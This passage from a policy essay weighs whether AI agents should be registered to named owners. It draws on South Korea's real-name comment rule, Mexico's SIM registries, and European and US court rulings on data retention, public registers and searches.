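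In *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship*, the human rights groups Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 (2025) warned that the draft would further restrict free expression and access to information, and hinder the work of human rights defenders. Their warning concerned an earlier text, and the service started as voluntary. But critics continued to object that it increases government control, as Lemos (2025) reported in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*.

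Both descriptions can be accurate, because the service can reduce what companies know about people while making the police ministry more important to people's lives online. The agent system has the same effect. If the ministry's face check wrongly rejects someone, that person cannot bind an agent. He and colleagues note that face recognition fails some groups more often than others, and they leave any appeal to the ministry.

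The criticism about access to information matters more as agents do more of people's reading. If a news archive or search service demanded the credential, it would keep a proof of each visit, and officials could learn the reader's name from a proof by making two requests. He and colleagues justify tracing only for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or a broken contract. A rule that let services demand credentials for payments and contracts, but not for searching or reading, would fit that justification and let the campaigner and the lawyer use an agent without leaving such a record.

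## What happened when phone and internet users had to register their identity

No country has yet required people to register their AI agents for long enough to show the effects. But governments have required phone users and online commenters to register their identities, so that officials could trace scam calls and abusive posts. South Korea required registration for comments on large websites from 2007 to 2012, and Mexico is making its third attempt to link every mobile number to a named owner.

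### South Korea's real-name rule

The Korean parliament acted after a series of incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed people's identities and attacked them. The rule took effect in July 2007 and worked like this:

1. Someone who wanted to comment gave their name and usually their resident registration number, a 13-digit number that identifies each resident.
2. The website had these details checked, in practice mostly by a credit-rating agency.
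3. The commenter could then post under a nickname, so other readers did not see the name.
4. The website kept the identity data until six months after the post came down. If nobody ever deleted the post, it could end up keeping the data indefinitely.

This was a closed register, but each website held its own part of it. The rule covered 35 sites in 2007. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator exempted blogs, personal pages and social networks because it regarded them as private.

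### Did the abuse stop?

The best evidence for the rule comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). They looked for 34 swear words on the political board of a large portal where people wrote under nicknames. The share of posts containing at least one fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. In the same period a year earlier, the share rose from 5.95% to 6.68%, so the season does not explain the fall. On a newspaper's board that already displayed real names, the share barely changed.

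People who posted more than 15 times a month accounted for over half of the drop in posts with swearing after Korea's identity rule took effect. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before the rule, the frequent posters among them were more likely to swear again than similar posters a year earlier. So part of the drop probably came from a change in who was posting. Most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up before the law, and existing members did not have to do anything new. The rule may have worked mainly by reminding people that they could be traced, an effect that could fade over time.

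Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system on internet bulletin boards*, found that on one portal, abuse fell in replies but not in original posts. People also wrote less and deleted more. Cho and Kim point out that this study covered only the ten days before and after the change, and they found no lasting drop in participation in their own study.

Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign. The regulator had announced that it would drop the identity-check rule, and some sites had stopped checking. The study found that compulsory checks increased abusive comments, whereas people who chose to comment through a social media profile were more polite. Neither result is conclusive, because the sites decided for themselves whether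 to keep checking, and people who volunteer their profile may be more polite anyway.

The regulator's study reportedly found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, a figure that Poynter (2012) took from the technology site TechCrunch. Together, these results suggest that identity registration had a small effect on some people in some places, and possibly none during an election.

Identity checks may have more effect where people have a reputation for accuracy to protect. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that adopted it relative to the other. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the study covers only two platforms, and sharing investment tips is very different from arguing about politics.

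### The breach and the Constitutional Court

In July 2011 hackers allegedly stole the details of a reported 35 million people, in a country of about 50 million, from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that South Korea's real-name rule made the breach worse. That is probably right, although a portal that checked identities before 2007 would have held some of this data anyway. The rule took away the option of not keeping it. A website that receives only confirmation that a user's identity has been checked, as ordinary sites normally do from the Chinese police ministry's service, has no real names for hackers to steal.

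On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted that fighting defamation was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were in principle a suitable means, but found that the rule failed the tests of necessity and balance.

In considering whether the rule was necessary, the judges noted that investigators could often find abusers through their computer's internet address, and that websites could already remove or block illegal posts. An abuser might escape by using somebody else's computer, but could also do so under the rule by entering somebody else's name and registration number. The judges also objected that sites might keep the data indefinitely, and wrote that the rule "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

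The Court found little benefit to outweigh these drawbacks. The regulator's research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. Korean users could switch to foreign websites or social networks, which left Korean sites at a disadvantage, although the Court gave no figures for how many people had switched. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not comment. The Court also saw a significant risk that users' data would be used for other purposes when police requested it from websites.

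The Court struck down a similar rule for comments at election time in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). In 2022, however, it upheld identity checks on public bodies' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld identity checks for mobile phone contracts in its *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Telecommunications Services* (2019). The European Court of Human Rights similarly accepted a German SIM card law in 2020. The Korean majority stressed that the check takes place before the customer communicates with anyone, so it does not reveal whom they call. The phone company also deletes the last six digits of the customer's registration number afterwards. Two dissenting judges argued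 that anonymous communication is morally neutral and that not everyone who uses an anonymous phone intends to commit a crime.

A register in which Ana binds her agent once looks more like the phone contract in the 2019 ruling, while a system that stores a proof each time the agent acts, as China's can, looks more like the comment rule in the 2012 ruling.

### Mexico's three attempts

Compulsory registration of SIM cards, the chips that connect a phone to a network, is far more common than real-name rules for online comments. About 160 governments require it for prepaid cards, according to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*. GSMA is the trade body for mobile operators, which have to pay for the checks.

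Mexico first introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. An assessment had found that it did not help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*.

In 2021 Mexico's government tried again, this time with biometric data, and again cited kidnapping and extortion. The telecoms regulator, the data protection institute and a group of senators challenged the law. In April 2022 nine of the Supreme Court's 11 judges voted to invalidate the whole register, as Garrison and Hilaire (2022) report in *Mexico's top court strikes down cellphone registry with biometric user data*. The judges thought officials could have accessed the data without a judge's authorisation and that less invasive measures were available, according to the campaign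 group Access Now in *Mexico's president can prevent a privacy disaster*. AP's *Mexican court strikes down cellphone personal date registry* (2022) adds that extortionists usually call from stolen or disposable phones, sometimes from inside prisons, which the law would not have affected much.

The third scheme began on 9 January 2026 and differs in several respects:

| | 2021 law | 2026 scheme |
|---|---|---|
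| What people hand over | Biometric data such as fingerprints or eye scans | Name, population registry code (CURP) and official ID, with a live face check if they register online |
| Who holds the data | The telecoms regulator | The phone companies |
| Who can see it | The police | Whoever has a judge's order, according to the regulator |
| People who do not register | Could not have a line | Lose their service, except for emergency calls |
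| Outcome | Struck down before it started | In force, with a last deadline of 31 December 2026 |

The regulator says online checks delete the face data immediately. These changes answer several of the 2022 objections, but Global Network Initiative's *La ampliación de la vigilancia estatal* finds the new scheme similar to the old one. The same package of laws makes phone companies keep records of customers' communications for two years and hand location data to the authorities. Even a modest register reveals much more when combined with those communications records.

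Mexicans were slow to register their phone lines. By 5 June, they had registered only 39.3% of the 144.5 million active lines, which an academic at the University of Guadalajara blamed on deep distrust of the government. Infobae's *Registro de celular con CURP* (2026) explains that the regulator then replaced the single deadline of 30 June with a calendar based on each number's last digit because of the low turnout. By early November the total had reached 96.3 million, or two thirds of active lines. Vanguardia's *Líneas telefónicas que deberán registrarse a la CURP* (2026) puts this at 80.3% of the lines expected to register. That implies an expected total of about 120 million and leaves more than 24 million active lines that are apparently not expected to register, some of which may be spare SIM cards.

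### Buying a phone in somebody else's name

In June a trader in a Guadalajara shopping centre offered a reporter a working SIM card for 60 pesos, about three dollars, and asked for no identification, according to El Informador's *Ante el registro de líneas telefónicas, crece el mercado negro de chips* (2026). An online seller in the state of Michoacán offered to register any line for 400 pesos using another, "anonymous" person's ID card, CURP, face scan and fingerprints, according to El Universal's *Imparable, mercado negro de chips; ven fracaso en el registro de celulares*.

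El Universal's *Mercado negro de chips supuestamente registrados es investigado por la CTR* reports the regulator's reply that such offers were either scams or cards that had been active before January and would stop working after the deadline. The second explanation may well be true of the Guadalajara cards, which nobody claimed to have registered. But the deadline then moved, so a buyer who picked an unregistered number ending in 9 could expect to use it until the end of December.

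The journalist Pamela Cerdeira bought a SIM card for 200 pesos and found that somebody had already registered it. She then searched the regulator's portal to see whether anyone had used her identity in the same way, and found a number she did not know under her name, according to Infobae's *Periodista investiga venta de chips registrados* (2026). If someone had used that line for extortion, the register would have led the police to her.

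Phone company staff can also undermine registration. El Punto Crítico's *Persiste venta informal de SIMs sin registro oficial* (2026) describes a customer who went to a company's shop in the summer to switch two lines and told reporters that employees had offered him two SIM cards already in someone else's name. This is one man's account, but criminals in Tanzania also buy pre-registered cards. According to The Citizen's *Crime*, governments there and elsewhere have typically left registration to vendors, with little quality control.

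Many people who use a SIM card registered in another person's name are not criminals. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) reports on interviews with people in Kenya and Tanzania. Most supported registration because they thought it improved security, but several said it could force people to borrow or buy someone else's card. One said they had lost their ID and could not get a card with a photocopy. A person in that position depends on the card's owner, who may have to answer for someone else's calls.

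### Has SIM registration reduced crime?

Nobody has shown that mandatory SIM registration reduces crime. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that it does so directly. GSMA has a reason to say this because its members bear the costs of registration, but Krishnakumar, who has less at stake, reached much the same view. His law review article *Missed Connections?*, which covers the period up to the end of 2018, found that the evidence governments offered was largely anecdotal. He also notes that the United States, Britain and Israel, all frequent targets of terrorism, had not made registration compulsory.

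This does not prove that registration fails. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, and governments often introduce registration because crime is already rising. A convincing study would compare places that introduced the same rule at different times, as the Chinese platform study does, and would count only crimes that depend on phones. The available figures are cruder. PRNigeria's *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria's NIN-SIM Policy* cites more than 4,700 kidnapping victims in 2024 and 2025, despite compulsory registration, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

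There is also some evidence that registration helps investigators. Isa Pantami, the former minister who introduced Nigeria's policy, knows of three kidnapping investigations in which the register helped, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals*. He is defending his own policy, but he also complains that the authorities hardly use the register, which makes his account more credible. Still, three cases are very few for a register that covers a country of more than 200 million people.

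A case from Niger shows why such successes are hard to interpret. In 2013, after Niger had cut off a third of its mobile phones to fight crime, a police source said officers had followed phones and SIM cards from Niger through Nigeria to Mali. They found the number of an intermediary between Boko Haram and al-Qaeda's North African branch, according to AFP's *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime* (2013). The police may have done this from call records alone, without registered names, because the records show which numbers call each other.

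### Leaks and new uses

In a larger breach than Korea's, a user called Bjorka advertised 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records in 2022, including names, phone numbers and national identity numbers, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. A national identity number is much harder to change than a phone number, so the harm from a leak can last for decades. Sellers can also use leaked identities to register SIM cards in other people's names, so a leak from a register can supply the black market that defeats it.

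Function creep can be legal. Mexican phone companies linked some contract customers' numbers to their identities without asking, using data the customers had given to open an account. The regulator approved this because the companies had already verified the information. The result is fairly harmless in itself, but some customers complained.

Police access to users' data is a more serious problem. On the day Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule for online comments, the Korean civic group PSPD called on internet portals to stop passing users' information to investigators (*Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration*, 2012). The Court had dismissed the part of the case about the law under which investigators request this data, so investigators could still request it.

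In December 2021 reports alleged that a new Korean anti-corruption office had obtained the phone records of opposition politicians, journalists and their relatives. Phone records can show which numbers a journalist called, but an investigator needs a register of owners to identify the journalist's sources from those numbers.

### From phones to agents

The trade in other people's names would be a bigger problem with agents. A fraudster who pays 400 pesos for a registered phone line and makes 100 calls on the first day has paid 4 pesos a call for the line. If 400 pesos bought a registered identity for an agent, he could run 1,000 copies that each sent 1,000 messages that day, and the identity would cost him 0.0004 pesos a message. A register could limit how many copies each person runs, as Estonia's plan for one agent per person tries to do, but a limit low enough to hinder the fraudster would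 also hinder Ana.

Scale helps investigators a little, because a million messages under one identifier are easier to notice than 100 phone calls, and the registry operator could stop them all by revoking one entry. This works only if recipients report the messages and somebody adds up the reports. The person named on the entry may also be in Cerdeira's position, and revoking it would switch off their own agents.

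Pantami's three kidnapping cases are a poor guide to how well registering agents would work. The phone network needs to know which SIM card a phone is using, so the police often start with a number and need only a name. An agent can visit a website disguised as an ordinary browser and leave no identifier to look up in a register. Services would have to recognise agents reliably before an agent register could offer the same benefit as a phone register.

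The modest improvement on the Korean portal may not carry over to agents either. It probably came from people who thought twice before typing an insult. Ana is not there when her agent acts, and may have given it instructions a week earlier. Being registered might still lead her to set a lower spending limit, or lead a company to test its agents more carefully. This effect seems more likely for companies, which expect lawsuits, but the Korean studies did not measure it.

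Koreans could avoid the comment rule by moving to foreign websites because they only wanted somewhere to talk. An agent buying from a particular shop in Seoul has to deal with that shop, wherever the agent runs. Checks by shops, banks and airlines should therefore be harder to avoid than the comment rule was. A duty on providers in one country would be as easy to avoid as the Korean rule, since people could choose a foreign provider or run an open model at home. Unless shops accepted credentials from abroad, their checks would also turn away honest foreign customers, repeating the Korean treatment of foreigners.

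Mexico has taken most of a year to register two thirds of its phone lines, and people can start new agents much faster than they buy phones, so a campaign with deadlines would never catch up. Agent providers could work faster by following how Mexican phone companies treated contract customers and registering their customers' agents automatically from the account details they already hold. This could cover most honest customers within days, but it would include Ana without asking her and leave out everyone who runs their own agent.

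## How courts have judged compulsory registers and stored data

The Korean judges who struck down the real-name rule and the Mexican judges who struck down the phone register both thought a less intrusive measure was available. Since 2014, European judges have been asking whether less intrusive measures would do in place of storing phone and internet records, and their rulings are the best guide to how courts might treat a compulsory register of agents.

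Two European courts matter here. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, can strike down EU laws and decides what EU law lets national governments do. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU. It hears complaints against a larger group of countries and usually gives governments more discretion.

### Everyone's phone records, for up to two years

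In 2006 the EU made phone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications so that the police could use them against serious crime. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court of Justice declared the law invalid. The High Court (2015) in London reproduced the reasoning, which follows the questions of the proportionality test almost in order.

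The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. Two of the claimants and the Portuguese government pointed out that criminals could use anonymous services that the law did not cover. The judges replied that this made the law less useful but not unsuitable. An agent register would probably also count as suitable, despite stand-ins and disguised agents, because it only has to help somewhat.

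The law failed on necessity, for several reasons:

- It covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to crime and people whose work binds them to secrecy, such as lawyers.
- It let each country decide which crimes were serious, and did not require a court or independent body to approve police access beforehand.
- It set a storage period of six to 24 months without saying how to choose within that range or which data deserved the longer period.
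- Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data. They did not have to keep it in the EU, or destroy it irreversibly at the end.

The judges did not say which defect was decisive, so governments could hope that fixing a few would be enough. Tele2 and Watson (2016), which concerned Swedish and British laws, ended most of that hope. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that even the fight against terrorism and organised crime could not justify making companies keep everyone's records. Its main reason was that the records, read together, reveal a person's habits, home, movements and friends. The judges considered such a profile as sensitive as the content of the messages. They added that people are likely to feel constantly watched, and may use their phones less freely, when companies keep their data without telling them.

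EU law forbids any measure that destroys the "essence" of a right, however good its aim. In both rulings, the phone laws passed this test only because companies did not store the content of communications. An action log like Ana's, which may include the clinic's letter itself, does store content. A law that made every provider keep full logs could therefore fail before a judge weighed its benefits. An outline that recorded only which service the agent contacted and when would avoid this problem, but it would still closely resemble the phone records.

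The Court left governments the option of targeted storage, limited by time, place or group of people. Governments complain that targeting weakens investigations, is hard to carry out and raises constitutional problems of its own, according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026). Targeting may be easier with agents. A law on storing phone data has to select districts or people, which can easily become discriminatory, whereas a law on agents could select software by what it is allowed to do, such as moving more than 1,000 euros or phoning strangers.

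### What companies may keep about everyone

In October 2020 the Court ruled on challenges to French and Belgian laws, the best known brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. It kept its general ban but allowed an exception for a genuine and serious threat to national security. A country facing such a threat can order companies to store everyone's records for as long as strictly necessary, and can extend the order if the threat continues (SCL, *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns*, 2020).

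The power to extend has proved important. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the scholar L. M. Landerer, who argues that France is "creatively exploiting" the exception. The French public prosecutor has affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994, so the emergency has become normal. France's highest courts consider this legitimate, but lawyers disagree. A renewable emergency clause in an agent law could also become permanent in practice.

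The judges also ranked stored data by how much it reveals, and decided what could justify keeping it about everybody:

| What companies store about all their customers | What could justify it after the 2020 ruling |
|---|---|
| Records of calls, messages and locations | A serious threat to national security |
| The internet address behind each connection | Serious crime, or a threat to national security |
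| Customers' names and contact details | Any crime |

A register that only links Ana's name to her agent's identifier resembles the bottom row, while the provider's record of everything the agent did resembles the top row. A law that required only the register would be much easier to defend than one that required both, though lawmakers tend to propose them together. The comparison is imperfect because these rulings interpret a directive on electronic communications that would not cover every agent provider. But the rulings also rest on rights to privacy and data protection, which apply to EU law in general.

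### Separate storage and the pirated film

The law described in the middle row of the table changed in April 2024. A French authority pursues people who share pirated films and music. Copyright holders record the internet addresses of the people sharing, and the authority asks internet companies for the customers' names to send them warnings. Four associations, including La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decree that allows this. They seemed likely to win because sharing a film is not a serious crime, and in 2020 the Court had called general storage of these addresses a serious intrusion.

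The challengers lost in the EU's Court of Justice, which sat as a full court, as it does only for exceptionally important cases. The Court held that a country can make companies store everyone's internet addresses to fight any crime, provided that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a customer's private life from them. To ensure this, companies must keep a "genuinely watertight separation" between the addresses, the names and everything else, according to the Court's press release, *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024). The judges also considered that the address may be the only way to find someone who commits an offence entirely online. That argument would help a government that wanted to trace fraud by agents with no account or card payment behind them.

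The Court required the authority to get approval from a court or independent body before linking the same customer to further works after two warnings, because a longer list of titles can reveal more about a person, including their politics or sex life.

La Quadrature du Net objects in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the Court's ruling lets officials look up people's identities automatically and on a mass scale, for petty purposes and without a judge's prior approval. In *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accuses the judges of rewriting their own case law to rescue one French scheme. Some scholars call the ruling a reversal, while others read it as limited to its particular facts. M. Rojszczak, whom Mildebrath and González Vidal also cite, thinks the Court paid too little attention to the authorities' ability to combine the data later.

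On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, suggested applying the same reasoning to all phone and location records. An advocate general proposes a solution before the judges decide. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his opinion, which concerns a Belgian law of 2022. He proposed that governments could require storage of everyone's data under strict conditions, if companies kept the categories of data apart for the whole period and nobody could combine them. He thought the Belgian law failed because it did not require this separation and sometimes let companies decide what to keep and for how long. The law firm Matheson (2026), in *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms*, sees a shift in focus from what companies store to how they store it. The opinion does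 not bind the judges, who had only begun their deliberations when he delivered it.

If they follow him, a compulsory register that stores identities separately from agent records, as China's voluntary system does, would have a better chance of being upheld in Europe than one that keeps them together. Separate storage would be harder to apply to action logs. It works for phone records because an investigator can often use one category alone. An agent's log is useful mainly because it shows a sequence, for example that the agent read an email containing hidden instructions and then paid a stranger. If the provider stored emails and payments so that nobody could match them, Ana would have more privacy, but nobody could find out how the thief got her money.

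### When anyone can look up the owner

In WM and Sovim (2022), the Court of Justice considered public access to a register, rather than police access as with phone records.

An EU directive against money laundering required member states to let anyone find out who really owns a company. Luxembourg set up a public register of owners in 2019. A company owner known as WM, one of the claimants in a legal challenge, said that publishing his details would put him and his family at risk of kidnapping and extortion because his work took him to dangerous countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule on public access. According to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the intrusion was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to the aim. An unlimited number of strangers could learn about a person's wealth and investments, then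 copy the information and pass it on, so the owner could never get it back.

The judges did not object to the register itself or to officials using it. An earlier version of the directive had opened it to people with a "legitimate interest", but the EU later dropped that condition, partly because it was hard to define. The Court did not accept this difficulty as a justification. It said that journalists and campaigners who investigate money laundering have such an interest, as do people likely to do business with the company.

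This is a problem for the public registers that some scholars want. Hadfield's public record of who answers for each agent, or an A-corp register that anyone could search for the owner's name, would expose far more people than a list of company owners does, and most of them would be ordinary customers. But the airline about to sell Ana a ticket is the kind of trading partner the Court had in mind. A register might survive a legal challenge if it showed her name to a business only when her agent tried to make a contract with that business, and not to a neighbour who merely had the agent's identifier.

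### A name for every German SIM card

Courts have also upheld compulsory registration. German law requires phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who gets a phone number, including prepaid customers whom the company has no need to identify. Two brothers, Patrick and Jonas Breyer, complained that this ended anonymous phone use for millions of innocent people.

In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the Breyer brothers' complaint by six votes to one. The limited scope of the data was decisive. It did not show whom the brothers had called or where they had been, so the judges considered the intrusion fairly small. They also found the safeguards satisfactory, since the law specified which authorities could ask for the data and independent data protection bodies could check the requests. The brothers argued that criminals could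 easily evade the rule with false names or foreign cards. The judges answered, much as the Luxembourg court had in 2014, that a law is not useless just because people can evade it.

The brothers also had a reasonable argument that Germany did not need a register, since most of Europe managed without one. According to EDRi's *ECtHR* (2020), 15 of the countries under the Strasbourg court required buyers of prepaid cards to register and 32 did not. The judges instead concluded from this lack of agreement that each country could choose for itself. The Luxembourg court might have given Germany less leeway, because it insists on what is strictly necessary, although in its own 2020 ruling it also treated customers' names as relatively harmless.

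One judge, Carlo Ranzoni, dissented. Vermeulen (2020), a researcher at Ghent University, thinks Ranzoni was wrong about the result but notes that the majority cited the Luxembourg court's rulings only where they suited it. Patrick Breyer's *No right to anonymous communications* (2020) makes the more basic complaint that whistleblowers and people seeking advice often keep quiet unless they can be anonymous. The majority treated the case as one about stored personal data and did not decide whether people have a right to communicate anonymously.

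### Approval, time limits and notice

Compared side by side, the European rulings show which facts carried weight:

| Ruling | Whose data | What it reveals | Who can see it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Rights Ireland (2014) | Nearly everyone in the EU | Contacts, movements and habits | Police, with no EU requirement of prior approval | Law struck down |
| French anti-piracy case (2024) | Internet customers in France | The name behind an address, if companies keep other data apart | One authority, at first without a judge | Allowed, with conditions |
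| WM and Sovim (2022) | Company owners | Wealth and investments | Anyone | Public access struck down |
| Breyer (2020) | Everyone with a German phone number | Name, address, date of birth and number | Authorities named in the law | Upheld |

Courts upheld the German register and the French scheme even though both covered everyone. They rejected laws that covered everyone when the data also revealed a lot. These rulings suggest that a register of all agents that holds little data on each is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a full record of what they do.

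The need for prior approval also grows with how much a search could reveal. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Austrian police had tried to unlock a man's phone after customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. Van Bael & Bellis (2025), a law firm, reports that police need permission from a court or independent body before they search a phone's data, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Court did not limit such searches to serious crime, so a minor case can justify one with that approval. Ana's agent log is closer to the contents of her phone than to a phone book, so the same rule would suit it. The firm adds that another advocate general has argued against always requiring a judge's approval when competition officials read work emails in a raid on a company, which suggests that logs of business agents might get less protection.

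Judges also want reasons for how long data is stored. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that most EU governments want data kept for about a year, and for at least six months. Italy effectively requires six years for terrorism and organised crime, and its highest criminal court has upheld this. Figures from 2011 indicate that around 90% of the records police asked for were no more than six months old, and around 70% were no more than three months old. Given these figures, a government would have difficulty justifying two years of storage.

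Courts also give weight to whether people are told that their records were read, but more as a supporting reason than a decisive one. In Tele2 and Watson, the judges required officials to tell the people affected, once doing so could no longer harm the investigation. China's design would not meet this requirement because the traced person is never told. Estonia's tracker comes closer, provided that its delays in informing people eventually end.

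The remaining factor is whether a milder measure would do. Privacy groups favour a "quick freeze". Companies keep only what they need for their own business, and when a crime comes to light, the police order them to preserve the relevant part before they delete it. For agents, it could work like this:

1. A supplier reports that an agent took goods worth 3,000 euros and never paid.
2. The police order the provider to preserve that agent's log, which the provider would otherwise delete after 30 days.
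3. A judge decides whether the police may read it.

A quick freeze preserves the log in question without affecting anyone else's. But if the supplier waits six weeks to complain, there may be nothing left to freeze, and a person running their own agent may have kept nothing. Governments make the same objection about phone companies, whose records vary widely. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, says that quick freeze is no substitute for compulsory storage of internet addresses.

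Another idea under discussion in Europe is the "login trap", in which a website passes on a suspect's internet address the next time that person logs in. A service could do the same when a suspicious agent returned, without identifying everyone else's agents in advance. This would not help against a fraudster who never comes back.

### How much proof do judges ask for?

Courts have judged the suitability of data retention on surprisingly little evidence. In Škoberne v. Slovenia (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing phone traffic could be of considerable importance, while admitting that no empirical data showed it. Mildebrath and González Vidal find that solid figures on the benefits of data retention are scarce or missing. In a 2020 study for the European Commission, researchers could not get reliable statistics from police forces on how many cases had been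 decided by the records.

The first academic study of how compulsory storage affects crime rates appeared in 2026 and covered 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019. Crime began to fall at least a year after a country introduced compulsory storage, and the effect then grew. Arrests and prosecutions did not explain the fall, which seems to have happened because people felt watched. If so, these laws reduce crime through the same feeling of constant surveillance that the Luxembourg judges counted against them. This is only one study, and countries that stored records may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

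The lenient approach helps governments that want to register agents, because a plausible argument about fraud would probably satisfy a European court. But weak evidence can still count against a law later in the test, as it did against the Korean real-name rule. A government would be wise to collect figures from the start, such as how many traces led to the right person and how many to a stand-in.

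### Can anyone weigh privacy against safety?

The fourth question is whether the gain is worth the intrusion, and some lawyers think judges have no way of answering it. In a 1988 trade case, US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia complained that this kind of balancing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Ana's privacy and a fraud victim's savings can't be measured in the same unit. These lawyers argue that judges who compare them anyway are following their own preferences, and that an elected parliament has a better right to do that.

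The Luxembourg court's rulings on internet addresses give these critics some support. The Court rated storing the addresses as a serious intrusion in 2020 and as possibly not serious in 2024, although an address reveals the same things as before. The Court would say that separate storage made the difference. But if a condition on storage can turn a serious intrusion into a minor one, the classification is more flexible than it appears under the test.

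Peter Charleton, a judge of Ireland's Supreme Court, argues in *EU Data Nullification, Confusion and the Rule of Law* that EU rulings protect privacy in an excessively abstract form at the expense of concrete rights. From the victim's perspective, a feeling of being watched matters little compared with a murder. In one Irish case, police used phone records to help convict a man of murder, and his challenge led the Court of Justice in 2022 to repeat its ban on the general storage of such records.

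In the best-known reply, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy argues that judges don't need a common unit, only a rough scale that applies to both sides. They can rate both the intrusion and the harm from doing without the measure as light, moderate or serious. People often compare unlike things this way, as when they choose between a better salary and a shorter journey to work. Making a company put its name on a register is a light intrusion, and preventing large-scale fraud is a serious aim, so the requirement is easy to justify. When both sides are equally serious, Alexy leaves the choice to parliament.

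This reply works for clear cases but not for close ones, which are the ones that reach the highest courts. Judges usually settle cases on necessity, as in 2014, and this still involves weighing privacy against safety, though defenders can argue that it doesn't. A milder measure nearly always works slightly less well, as quick freeze would for late complaints, so a judge who calls it good enough has already decided that the lost cases matter less than the gained privacy. The test does make judges set out their reasoning, so a reader can see that the German register survived because it held so little data, and can argue with that.

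### Searches and anonymous speech in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so American judges usually first decide whether the government has carried out a search at all. If it has not, the government does not have to show that the measure was necessary or proportionate.

In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a US aviation agency rule that requires most drones above 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to broadcast a serial number, their position and the position of the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal. Tyler Brennan, who flies and sells drones, had called this constant surveillance without a warrant. The court held that people cannot reasonably expect a drone's location to be private when they fly it outdoors, according to Midpage's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*. The agency keeps owners' names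 in a separate file under privacy rules and can disclose them only for enforcement and safety purposes.

The drone scheme looks a lot like a closed register of agents, with a public identifier and a private name. But the court's reason for upholding it would not apply well to agents, because a drone flies where everybody can see it, while Ana's agent spends much of its time in her mailbox. The court also ruled only on the rule as a whole, and Vacek, in *Brennan v. Dickson*, points out that a person whom officials had tracked could still sue.

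The main ruling on records that companies hold is now *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had a warrant that required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the crime. Google first gave them locations without names. The police narrowed the list in two steps, received three names, and charged one of the men, Okello Chatrie.

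The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. Under an older rule, the third-party doctrine, police can get bank records and dialled phone numbers without a warrant because the customer has already shared them with a company. The majority refused to extend that rule to phone locations. Google logged a position about every two minutes, accurate to around 20 metres, and the judges thought people do not truly share such data just by using their phones normally. The short period the police had asked for made no difference. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid.

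Chatrie probably helps Ana more than it helps a register's opponents. The majority compared the location record to emails, documents and calendars that users keep on a company's servers and still regard as their own. An agent's log draws on all three, so police would probably need a warrant to read it. A register entry with her name and her agent's identifier looks more like the phone numbers in the older cases, and might get no protection. The Fourth Amendment also applies mainly to what officials obtain. So a law that made providers store everyone's logs for two years, which is what troubled the judges in Luxembourg, might raise no serious question until the police asked to see a log.

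Google responded in July 2025 by moving the location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants of this kind. An agent provider could do the same with its logs, unless the law required it to keep copies.

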